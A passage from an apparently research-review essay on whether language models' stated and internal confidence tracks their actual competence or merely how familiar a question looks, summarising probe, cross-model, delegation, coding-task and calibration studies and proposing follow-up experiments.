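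Together with the Gemma 2 experiments, this is strong evidence that familiarity can control whether a model answers. Researchers have done little to test whether it also controls the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Cheang and colleagues left stated confidence out of their study, and Brzezinka measured refusals and correctness.

In the closest test, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature to questions about known entities weakened this tendency, and adding the known-name feature to questions about unknown entities strengthened it slightly. So the familiarity signal does affect a model's answers about its own knowledge, but the effect was small in one direction, and the questions were about the entity, not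 a particular answer.

Researchers could test directly whether familiarity raises stated confidence by fixing the question and the model's answer, then asking the model for a percentage while steering the known-name feature up and down. If the percentage rose with the feature, familiarity would be raising stated confidence independently of the answer. If it stayed the same, a high percentage on a question with a famous name would more likely come from the answer the model had recalled. To run the same test on altered mathematics problems, researchers would first have to find a feature that responds to well-known problems the way the known-name feature responds to well-known names.

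## Whether the signal is about the model or about the question

Comparing models is another way to separate the two accounts. Suppose researchers ask Llama and Qwen where Ellen Gleditsch was born. The two models probably learned from similar web text, so her name should be about equally rare in their training data, but only one may have learned that the answer is Mandal. On the competence account, Llama's signals should predict whether Llama answers correctly better than Qwen's signals do. On the familiarity account, Qwen's signals should predict this about as well, because both models read the same question.

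The comparison isn't perfect, because models trained on similar text also tend to retain the same facts. Qwen's signals may therefore predict Llama's successes fairly well even if both sets of signals reflect competence. Familiarity can also differ between models. In the Polish experiments, further pretraining on Polish text made the familiarity signal follow page views more closely. If a model's own signals predict its successes better than another model's signals do, they contain information about that model, but this could concern what it has read rather than what it can answer.

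### Two models predicting each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion), to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, labelled with whether the target model had answered correctly, and tested it on about 3,500 others. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the target model's written answer.

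| Predictor | Target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. They emphasise that Qwen, given only the question, predicted Llama's results about as accurately as Llama did. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as any of the four question-only predictors.

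AUROC is more informative because it measures ranking. Qwen is the better predictor overall, so it helps to average over both targets. With the question alone, the average AUROC was 0.755 when the models predicted themselves and 0.743 when they predicted each other. With the answer shown, it was 0.813 and 0.830. Self-prediction was therefore better by about 0.01 with the question alone and worse by about 0.02 with the answer shown, and a test of this size can't reliably detect an advantage as small as 0.01.

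When Qwen was given the answers, it assessed the correctness of Llama's more accurately than that of its own. One likely reason is that Qwen tends to rate its own wrong answers as correct, whereas it may be able to answer correctly some questions that Llama missed.

Fine-tuning might have destroyed whatever self-knowledge the models had, so the team repeated the comparison on five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) predicted the successes of the other four models better than each predicted its own. On Mistral 7B's answers, for example, Qwen3 reached an AUROC of 0.844, while Mistral reached 0.633. Qwen3's lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers. The strength of the predictor mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers.

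The team also trained Qwen3 on the combined records of eight models, after which it predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own record alone. The combined records contain eight times as many examples, which could explain some of the gain. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar result for behaviour, where two small models trained on each other's records predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves.

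### Questions on which models disagree

Comparisons over a whole test set can hide a model's private information. Suppose a probe on Qwen's activations perfectly detected whether Qwen would answer correctly, but used no information specific to Llama. If the two models were both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, the probe would still be correct about Llama 80% of the time. Only the other 20%, where exactly one model is right, can show whether a signal is about Qwen or Llama.

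Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, built their test on this idea. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, in a further analysis, Qwen3 with 32 billion. For each model, they trained probes to predict which questions it would answer correctly, using activity at the last token of the question, before any answer. One probe used the model's own activity, and the others used the activity of other models processing the same question. Pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The researchers trained the probes on all the questions, then tested them on the full set and on only the questions where the models disagreed.

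The table gives the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best other model's probe, averaged over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
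| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Across all questions, only Gemma 2 had an advantage from its own activity, and Gemma's activity was usually the best predictor for the other models too. On factual questions where the models disagreed, every model in the table had a statistically significant advantage. A third factual set, Mintaka, gave weaker results once the team added the larger Qwen3 model. No model had an advantage in mathematics.

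Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, which implies that the best other probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. On all TriviaQA questions, the same calculation gives about 0.73 and 0.75. For the three smaller models, the published gains imply that a model's own probe scored 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements, little better than chance. The activity therefore contains some private information, but too little to be a useful warning on these questions.

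### What the selection costs

Disagreements make up only about a fifth of the questions. They tend to be borderline questions, on which the models' answers are less stable and harder to predict. Identifying them requires knowing which answers are right, so the result does not show how a probe would perform in ordinary use.

Selecting disagreements also puts other models' probes at a disadvantage. A probe trained on Qwen's activity to predict Llama's successes will partly learn to detect Qwen's own successes, because the two usually coincide. Among the disagreements, Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so this part of what the probe learned is always misleading. A perfect detector of Qwen's successes would have an AUROC of zero here. The team avoided retraining the probes on the disagreements because that would create the opposite problem, letting a probe learn to predict success for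 Llama whenever Qwen's activity indicated failure.

Some of Llama's advantage may come from a penalty on Qwen's probe, but that penalty exists only if Qwen's activity contains information specific to Qwen. Either way, at least one of the two models has private information about its successes. The disagreement test is therefore better evidence that such information exists than of how much there is.

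This private information could be about competence or about familiarity. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15, which fits the view that it comes from retrieving facts. In another test, the team kept only the names and nouns from each question and gave them to the model as a list after a phrase such as "This text discusses". Probes on this input recovered 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. On TriviaQA, a probe that scored 0.75 would have scored about 0.69 without seeing the full question. Much of the signal comes from the subject matter, as the familiarity account predicts, although the names also indicate what a model is likely to have retained.

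The words were just as informative on MATH, where they recovered 76%, perhaps because terms such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard problem. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, the probe using them performed at chance. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that mathematical difficulty depends on a problem's structure, which any model can detect. Timing could also matter, because a retained fact may already be active when the question ends, while a model has not yet begun to solve a mathematics problem. If the activity reflects only how hard such problems usually are, it would give little warning that the model may fail on an altered problem that closely resembles a famous one.

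### Consistent answers and correct answers

A signal can also be private to a model without indicating whether the model is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On topics that were not in the training data, the models' stated confidence before training was almost unrelated to this probability (a correlation of 0.04), while the trained predictions correlated with it at 0.73. The format also changed, because the models wrote their stated confidence as a number, while a probe read the trained predictions from their activity.

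Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with how consistently each model would give the same answer. They measured consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. With four options, an even spread has a consistency of 0. If a model gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 97% if it favours the right option and 1% if it favours a wrong one.

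On medical questions, the predictions of one Qwen3.5 model correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted less than 25%, the rate expected from guessing, even though it was often almost certain of a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the new topics were much closer to the training data, the predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy.

Consistency differs between models, so it could produce the kind of advantage Ashuach and colleagues measured. But a model that always names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is as consistent as one that always names Honolulu. Training a model to predict its own accuracy may therefore leave it highly confident in errors that come from strong associations.

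### One scale with many thresholds

The tests so far use fine-tuned predictors or internal activity, but users usually see only a model's statements about itself. Pareto AI's blog post *LLM Metacognition* examines stated confidence in 19 models. The team used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, without the passages that contain the answers, so the models had to rely on memory. They asked each model to predict whether it could answer correctly, giving its reasoning first and then a yes or no.

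Models that answered yes more often were not noticeably more accurate. The slope of average accuracy against average confidence was 0.097 (p = 0.5). With only 19 models, this result can't rule out a moderate relationship. It is also weak evidence of how well each model ranks its own answers, because a model could answer yes only to questions it gets right and still have low average confidence.

In its second analysis, the team assumed that each model places every question on a hidden scale of how answerable it seems, and answers yes above some threshold. If one model answers yes to 90% of questions, another answers yes to 60%, and the first answers yes to every question the second does, they could be using the same scale with different thresholds. The team estimated how closely the scales of each pair of models matched, then looked for common factors behind all the scales.

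One shared factor explained 55% of the variance. A second explained 30%, but Pareto AI treats it as an artefact of models that say yes, or no, to almost everything. The post reports that a second factor still explained roughly 25% of the variance after the questions were shuffled, though one chart caption gives only about 2% for the shuffled data. Pareto AI concludes that the models share a rough sense of difficulty and differ mainly in how cautious they are.

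To check this, the team steered Mistral 7B, which was not among the 19 models, along the direction that separated its yes answers from its no answers. For each of the 19 models, they found the amount of steering that made Mistral's answers best match that model's. Agreement reached roughly 80%, and the best amount of steering closely followed each model's threshold (R² = 0.78, where 1 is a perfect fit).

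The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Pareto AI calculated the thresholds from how often each model said yes, and steering Mistral towards yes makes it say yes more often. The amount of steering would therefore follow the thresholds even if Mistral and the other model said yes to different questions. The 80% agreement is more relevant, but it also depends on how often the models say yes. Two models that each said yes to a random 90% of questions would agree 82% of the time, and the post does not report how much agreement to expect by chance.

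### Shared difficulty

The competence account also predicts a shared scale if models find the same questions hard. The models that Ashuach and colleagues tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so even perfect self-knowledge would give them similar patterns of confidence. To show that the shared factor is familiarity, researchers would have to compare it with counts in training data, which the post does not do. Comparing it with page views would be a simple start, since SQuAD's questions come from Wikipedia articles.

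Moran and Whiting (2026) turned the blog post into a paper, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, which tests 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. One factor again dominated the SQuAD results, but its share was smaller on legal questions and MMLU-Pro. The method's assumptions failed on some of the mathematics and coding tests, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

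They also tested individual self-knowledge more directly by checking, for each pair of models, whether the model that said yes tended to do better on the same question than the model that said no. The relationship was close to zero, and it disappeared once they accounted for differences in overall accuracy. They conclude that Claude's judgments of itself are as likely to describe Gemini's performance as its own. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general.

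Stated confidence also stopped tracking performance once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all models agreed. Some weakening was inevitable because the removed questions were the trivial and impossible ones, where a rough sense of difficulty works best. Still, confidence is least useful on the questions where the choice of model matters.

Mathematics at first seemed to be an exception. When Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models often tried to solve it before answering, so their confidence was a judgment about work already done rather than a forecast.

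Moran and Whiting's results may differ from Ashuach's factual results because confidence was expressed differently. Ashuach and colleagues read internal activity with trained probes, while Moran and Whiting asked for a single yes or no. A model's reasoning can contain more information than its final answer uses. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes or no, using surface features of the text the model wrote while judging itself.

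### Acting on confidence

Models may also use confidence that they do not report well. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to maximize their combined score. The prompt showed how the teammate had done on 50 earlier questions. Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on graduate science questions and obscure factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

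A model with useful self-knowledge should answer the questions it can get right and skip the rest. But a model could also skip questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, the type of answer required and, where he had them, human ratings of difficulty. He also asked the models that provide token probabilities what share of college-educated people would know the answer, which is the closest of his controls to familiarity. After these controls, the correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in an earlier test was at most 0.3, and few models showed a clear effect on all four question sets.

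The correlation was stronger with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models therefore seem to act on some signal related to token-probability confidence. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

Surface features of the questions often influenced decisions as much as this signal did, or more. In nearly 30% of the cases where a surface feature significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more of the questions with that feature even though they were better than average at answering them. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better on those questions in the earlier test. The familiarity account predicts this error when an answerable question looks hard.

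Ackerman also asked some of the models directly how likely they were to answer correctly. Compared with their decisions in the game, their stated confidence depended more on surface features and usually less on their earlier token probabilities. Asking a model to estimate its confidence may therefore be a particularly poor way to find out what it knows.

One objection is that the game offers delegating as a lettered option alongside the answers, so a model that strongly prefers one answer might choose it without assessing its confidence. When Ackerman made selected models decide whether to answer before they could choose an option, the effect shrank but generally remained.

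Ackerman's controls do not include whether other models answered the same question correctly. A model with a general sense of which questions language models get wrong could therefore do well in the game without knowing anything about itself. He found no difference between factual and reasoning questions, whereas Ashuach and colleagues found private information only for facts. A general sense of difficulty would help on both kinds of question, which could explain why the two results differ.

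A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. A model that can anticipate its first answer should avoid it. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than under a neutral prompt, and random or implausible choices could not explain the difference. Even the best models changed only about half as often as they should have.

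The delegation decisions rarely helped the team. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

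## Predicting success before attempting a task

In Ackerman's game, models had to judge a question before answering it, as agents must when they decide whether to take on a job. The model has no finished answer to draw on at this point, so the task's appearance can influence its prediction most. If familiarity drives such predictions, they should be reliable for kinds of task the model has often seen and unreliable for tasks that are new or only look familiar.

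### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to predict their success on a question before attempting it. The researchers had a model answer each question many times, then trained an extra output on the model to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. The predictions were accurate on questions like those in training and partly carried over to other kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

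Both accounts can explain the weakening. Suppose a predictor learns from trivia that a model correctly answers 60% of the questions that produce a certain signal. If the model correctly answers only 20% of the arithmetic problems that produce the same signal, the prediction will be 40 points too high, though the predictor may still rank the arithmetic problems well. A signal about competence can need rescaling for a new task as easily as a signal about familiarity can.

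The model's predicted chance of success also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, or a hint towards the solution of a word problem. A model that tracked its own ability should respond this way. But a document about Ellen Gleditsch also makes her name more familiar to the model, even if it doesn't say she was born in Mandal. Comparing documents that contain the answer with similar documents that leave it out would separate the two effects.

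In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activity of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded after each model had read a question but before it wrote anything. On several other sets of factual questions, a probe trained on general trivia was a better predictor of success than the models' own stated predictions, but it did not work on mathematics questions.

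The probe worked across factual datasets, so it had learned more than the quirks of one. However, it may have learned to detect familiar names rather than competence, because well-known names make questions easier in all of these datasets. The probe reached its full accuracy in the middle layers, where Ferrando and colleagues also found their features for known and unknown names. When models replied "I don't know", the probe's score was usually low, as expected if both the reply and the score depended on the name. A direct test would use questions that pair famous names with obscure facts. If the probe's score stayed high on those questions, that would favour the familiarity account.

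Either account could also explain the failure on mathematics. A word problem about apples contains no name to recognise, and the model has not yet begun to solve it, as with Ashuach and colleagues' probes.

### Overconfidence on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models' stated predictions of their own success on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the problem, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model tried the task in a separate run. They switched reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the problem in its hidden steps before predicting.

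Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above those they could not. The researchers ordered the models in each family from least to most capable, using average scores on four benchmarks. Overconfidence fell with each step up in capability among the Claude models, and their ability to rank the tasks seemed to improve, although most still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. Ackerman found clearer progress in newer models, but he measured choices in a game rather than stated percentages.

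A model could show high average confidence with only modest discrimination because it finds almost every short Python task familiar, or because it states high numbers out of habit. Barkan and colleagues did not measure how common each type of task was. However, each BigCodeBench task names the code libraries that the solution should use, so a researcher could count how often each library appears in public code. If familiarity raises confidence, the model should be more confident on tasks with popular libraries than on tasks with rare ones, even when it succeeds equally often on both.

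### Feedback after costly failures

In the second experiment, the model played a contractor. It received nine coding jobs in a row, could accept or decline each one, and earned $1 for correct code or lost $1 for incorrect code. Its earlier jobs and their outcomes stayed in the prompt, along with an instruction to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence. The model could do half of the jobs, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per job offered.

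Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Every model continued to predict a success rate above 50%, even after failing half the time.

The models that earned more had mostly not become better at telling the jobs apart. The average profit per offer, in dollars, is

profit = ½ × (share of doable jobs accepted − share of impossible jobs accepted)

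A model that accepts 98% of the jobs it can do and 90% of the jobs it can't earns 4 cents per offer. If it ranks the jobs the same way but raises its standard, so that it accepts 61% and 30%, it earns about 15 cents. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were close to rational given their stated probabilities, with some aversion to risk, but the decisions were poor because those probabilities were too high. After failing, some models became more cautious about every job but learned little about which jobs to avoid.

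The choice of jobs limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge, because the researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could have earned the full 50 cents with only a general sense of which tasks are hard for language models. Pareto AI found that the predictions of 19 models reflected this kind of shared sense of difficulty, and the contract results suggest that even this sense is rough.

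### Confidence during longer tasks

The third experiment allowed models to reason because its tasks were too long to solve without it. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that involves fixing reported faults in real software projects. After every command it ran, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. The first estimate came after only one command, so it was close to a prediction made before the attempt.

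All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked on a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected estimates to improve with familiarity. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail first improved, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they were failing. Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and discrimination.

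The slow rise in confidence on failing tasks resembles Koriat's letter experiment, in which recalling wrong letters strengthened people's feeling of knowing almost as much as recalling right ones. A model that has opened files and edited code has more material in its context, whether or not the edits are correct. The resemblance is only suggestive, since the study did not separate the amount of work the model had done from the quality of that work.

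The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so its finding that more capable models are no better at predicting their own success may not hold for current models.

### First impressions of hard problems

More recently, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their feeling of knowing from 0 to 1 before they tried a problem. The prompt for this rating banned any calculation. After solving the problem, the model rated its confidence in the answer. The 100 problems covered text, code and images.

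The table gives results for seven of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of ratings, so 0 is perfect.

| Model | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
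| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.584 | 0.481 |

The average AUROC was 0.72 before solving and 0.77 after, so most of the predictive signal in the models' confidence was available from the question alone. With 100 problems, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.1, and Trinity's is even less certain because it solved only four problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest calibration error before solving, at 0.132, which fits the Claude trend in the coding study, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had an error of 0.541.

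Two features of the design make it hard to say what the early ratings were based on. First, the problems came from different domains, and a model can predict its success fairly well just by knowing which domains are hard. In the study's main test on three benchmarks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 74% of the coding problems, 48% of the expert-level questions and 36% of the problems with images. A predictor that knew only which benchmark each problem came from would have had an AUROC of about 0.65. Second, the prompt asked for a reason along with the score and gave "I recognize this type of problem" as an example. This encourages the model to judge familiarity, so it is unclear whether it would have done so unprompted.

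Cao and colleagues used the two ratings to decide when Sonnet 4.6 should try a problem again. Accuracy across the three benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. It is unclear how much the early rating contributed. On a sample of 100 problems, the full system scored 47% and a version without the early rating scored 45%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

### Effort, ability and familiar topics

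*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ratings of the effort a task took and their ability to do it generally predicted errors as well as their confidence ratings did, or better. The study had 12 models rate seven things, including these three, from 1 to 10 on 38 tasks ranging from coding to proverbs and moral judgments. In the main experiments, the models gave their ratings after answering. Effort was most useful on tasks that depend on reasoning, while ability and confidence were most useful on tasks that depend on recall.

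The best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, depending on model type and task difficulty. This somewhat overstates the advantage. Confidence was one of the seven ratings compared, so the best rating could not do worse than confidence, and some of the gain would appear by chance. This problem does not affect the finding that effort added information when combined with confidence.

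Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that asking about these qualities before a task gives more reliable signals for choosing which tasks to answer. An effort rating made afterwards can draw on the length of the answer, but one made beforehand has to come from the question, so misleading appearances may distort it as much as they distort confidence. McCoy and colleagues' GPT-4 rated every cipher and counting task as easy after getting it wrong, and a model that recognises an altered puzzle might expect little effort for the same reason. Collecting effort ratings on original and altered versions would show whether appearances distort these ratings less than they distort confidence.

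Models can also judge their familiarity with topics by comparing them instead of scoring each one. In *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026) had models rank 15 topics by how well they knew them and also score each one directly, then compared both results with experts' ratings of what the models would know. The rankings agreed with the experts better than the scores did. Agreement was highest when the model compared each document with others that experts had already rated, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 1.0. Counts of search results from Bing, Google and Wikipedia agreed with the experts less well and less consistently.

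With 15 topics, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The experts' ratings were also estimates of what models know, not test scores, so the correlation shows that the models' ratings agree with expert opinion about which topics models know well. That agreement might come from a general impression of which subjects are obscure. The weak result for search counts matches Mozafari and colleagues' finding that page views are a poor substitute for training counts among rare entities. It is a reason to distrust web popularity as a measure of familiarity, but not evidence that the models' ratings were based on something other than familiarity.

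### Confidence without an answer

If a question's appearance alone inflated confidence, models should be overconfident even when they give no answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked models to estimate their scores on sets of ten questions. In one condition, a model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it only read them and estimated how many it could get right, and it answered them in a separate conversation. The table gives the average calibration errors, in percentage points, for expert-level science questions and easier college biology questions.

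| Model | Expert science, estimate with answers | Expert science, estimate alone | College biology, estimate with answers | College biology, estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 38.6 | 16.8 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50.2 | 16.1 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 15.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Leaving out the answers greatly reduced the error in the models' estimates of their own accuracy on hard questions. On easier questions, which the models answered correctly about 90% of the time, it made Llama and Claude underconfident. GPT-4o showed the largest effect on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Its accuracy on a sample of 100 questions was 36% in both conditions, but it estimated 78% when it answered and 25% when it did not.

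This is evidence against the simplest version of the familiarity account, because the questions were identical in both conditions. Much of the excess confidence seems to arise when the model produces an answer, a possibility Schunn and colleagues tested in people. A familiar question could still raise confidence indirectly by making an answer easier to produce. Xu and colleagues did not sort questions by familiarity, so their results don't show whether the drop was larger on familiar ones.

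Not every study finds that answering inflates confidence. Cao and colleagues found that calibration error was larger after solving than before for five of the nine models and smaller for the other four. Xu's models date from 2024 and answered without the long reasoning that current models use.

### Hard and easy questions

Stated confidence can also be wrong for a reason unrelated to familiarity. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

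*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested this with LifeEval, a question set with four levels of difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true chance. The type of question stays the same, so only the difficulty changes.

The models were underconfident with the twenty-year margin (80.5% stated, 92.0% true) and overconfident with the one-year margin (34.2% stated, 9.6% true). Between the two margins, stated confidence moved a bit more than half as far as it should have. A model that always gave the midpoint between 60% and the true chance would give 35% for the one-year margin and 76% for the twenty-year margin, close to the models' stated confidence. Such a model would be badly overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an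 easy one, even without using familiarity as a cue.

There are large differences behind the average. The last column below shows how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. It is about 0 if confidence adjusts fully for difficulty and about 1 if confidence does not change.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Mean true chance | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |
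| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.168 |
| Average of 6 other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.732 |

Claude Haiku 3 behaved almost as if it judged only the type of question, while DeepSeek-R1 hardly did so at all. But LifeEval states the margin in the question, so a model that knows roughly how lifespans vary can work out the odds. Few real tasks show their difficulty so directly. The models also gave their confidence together with the answer, so the results may not apply to predictions made before attempting a task. Reasoning brought no similar advantage in the SWE-bench experiment.

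Researchers could use easy questions to distinguish the hard-easy effect from the effect of familiarity. If difficulty alone matters, a model should be equally underconfident on easy questions about Marie Curie and equally easy ones about Ellen Gleditsch. If familiarity matters, it should be more underconfident on the questions about Gleditsch. Researchers would have to match the two sets on the model's measured accuracy, since questions that look easy to people may be hard for the model.

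### Readiness to commit

A confidence rating might also express how ready a model is to stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they gave their ratings.

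In the four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, typically by 0.13 AUROC for ratings on a scale of labels. Token-probability confidence predicted the two about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Ratings from the four reasoning models also predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

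The gap between the two predictions proves little by itself. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its ratings will predict its choices almost perfectly, even if they are just noisy estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probability. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would answer (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component tied to committing to an answer.

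That component could still be error. If a model's rating and its later choice both depend on the same flawed internal estimate, the estimate's errors will predict the choice but be unrelated to correctness. Evidence from the internal activity of one model, Gemma 4, is consistent with either interpretation. A probe on its activity just after an answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66. Shifting the activity along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

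Familiarity with a subject may itself make a model commit to an answer. The study held difficulty constant in one analysis but did not measure how well known the subjects were. Researchers could measure this for SimpleQA, which tests specific facts about people, places and events, by counting how often each subject appears in the training data. If the part of confidence not explained by difficulty follows these counts, and no longer predicts the choice when they are held constant, then familiarity explains it. If it predicts the choice equally well at every level of exposure, commitment has some other source. Predictions made before answering would also help, since a model cannot be committed to an answer it has not written, although it may already have retrieved one.

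### Playing a role

Stated confidence also depends on the role a model is given. Xu and colleagues told their three models to act as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and asked for confidence estimates without answers. The models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama and Claude became underconfident in every role defined by age, race or gender, and more so for some groups than others, while GPT-4o's estimates changed little.

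An assistant that has learned to sound like a capable professional might state high confidence in everything, regardless of how familiar the question is. This may have contributed to the overconfidence in Barkan's second experiment, where the model was told it was a software contractor, but models were also overconfident in the other two experiments.

Asking a model to play a role, such as a layman, should mostly raise or lower its confidence across a whole set of questions, while familiarity should change how the questions rank against one another. A researcher could separate the two effects by asking about famous and obscure subjects in each role, using questions that the model answers correctly equally often. If the model is still more confident about the famous subjects in every role, familiarity has an effect that the role does not explain. The layman role needs care, because the model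 may lower its confidence on obscure names on the grounds that a layman would not recognise them. Its confidence would then reflect what is familiar to the character more than what is familiar to the model.
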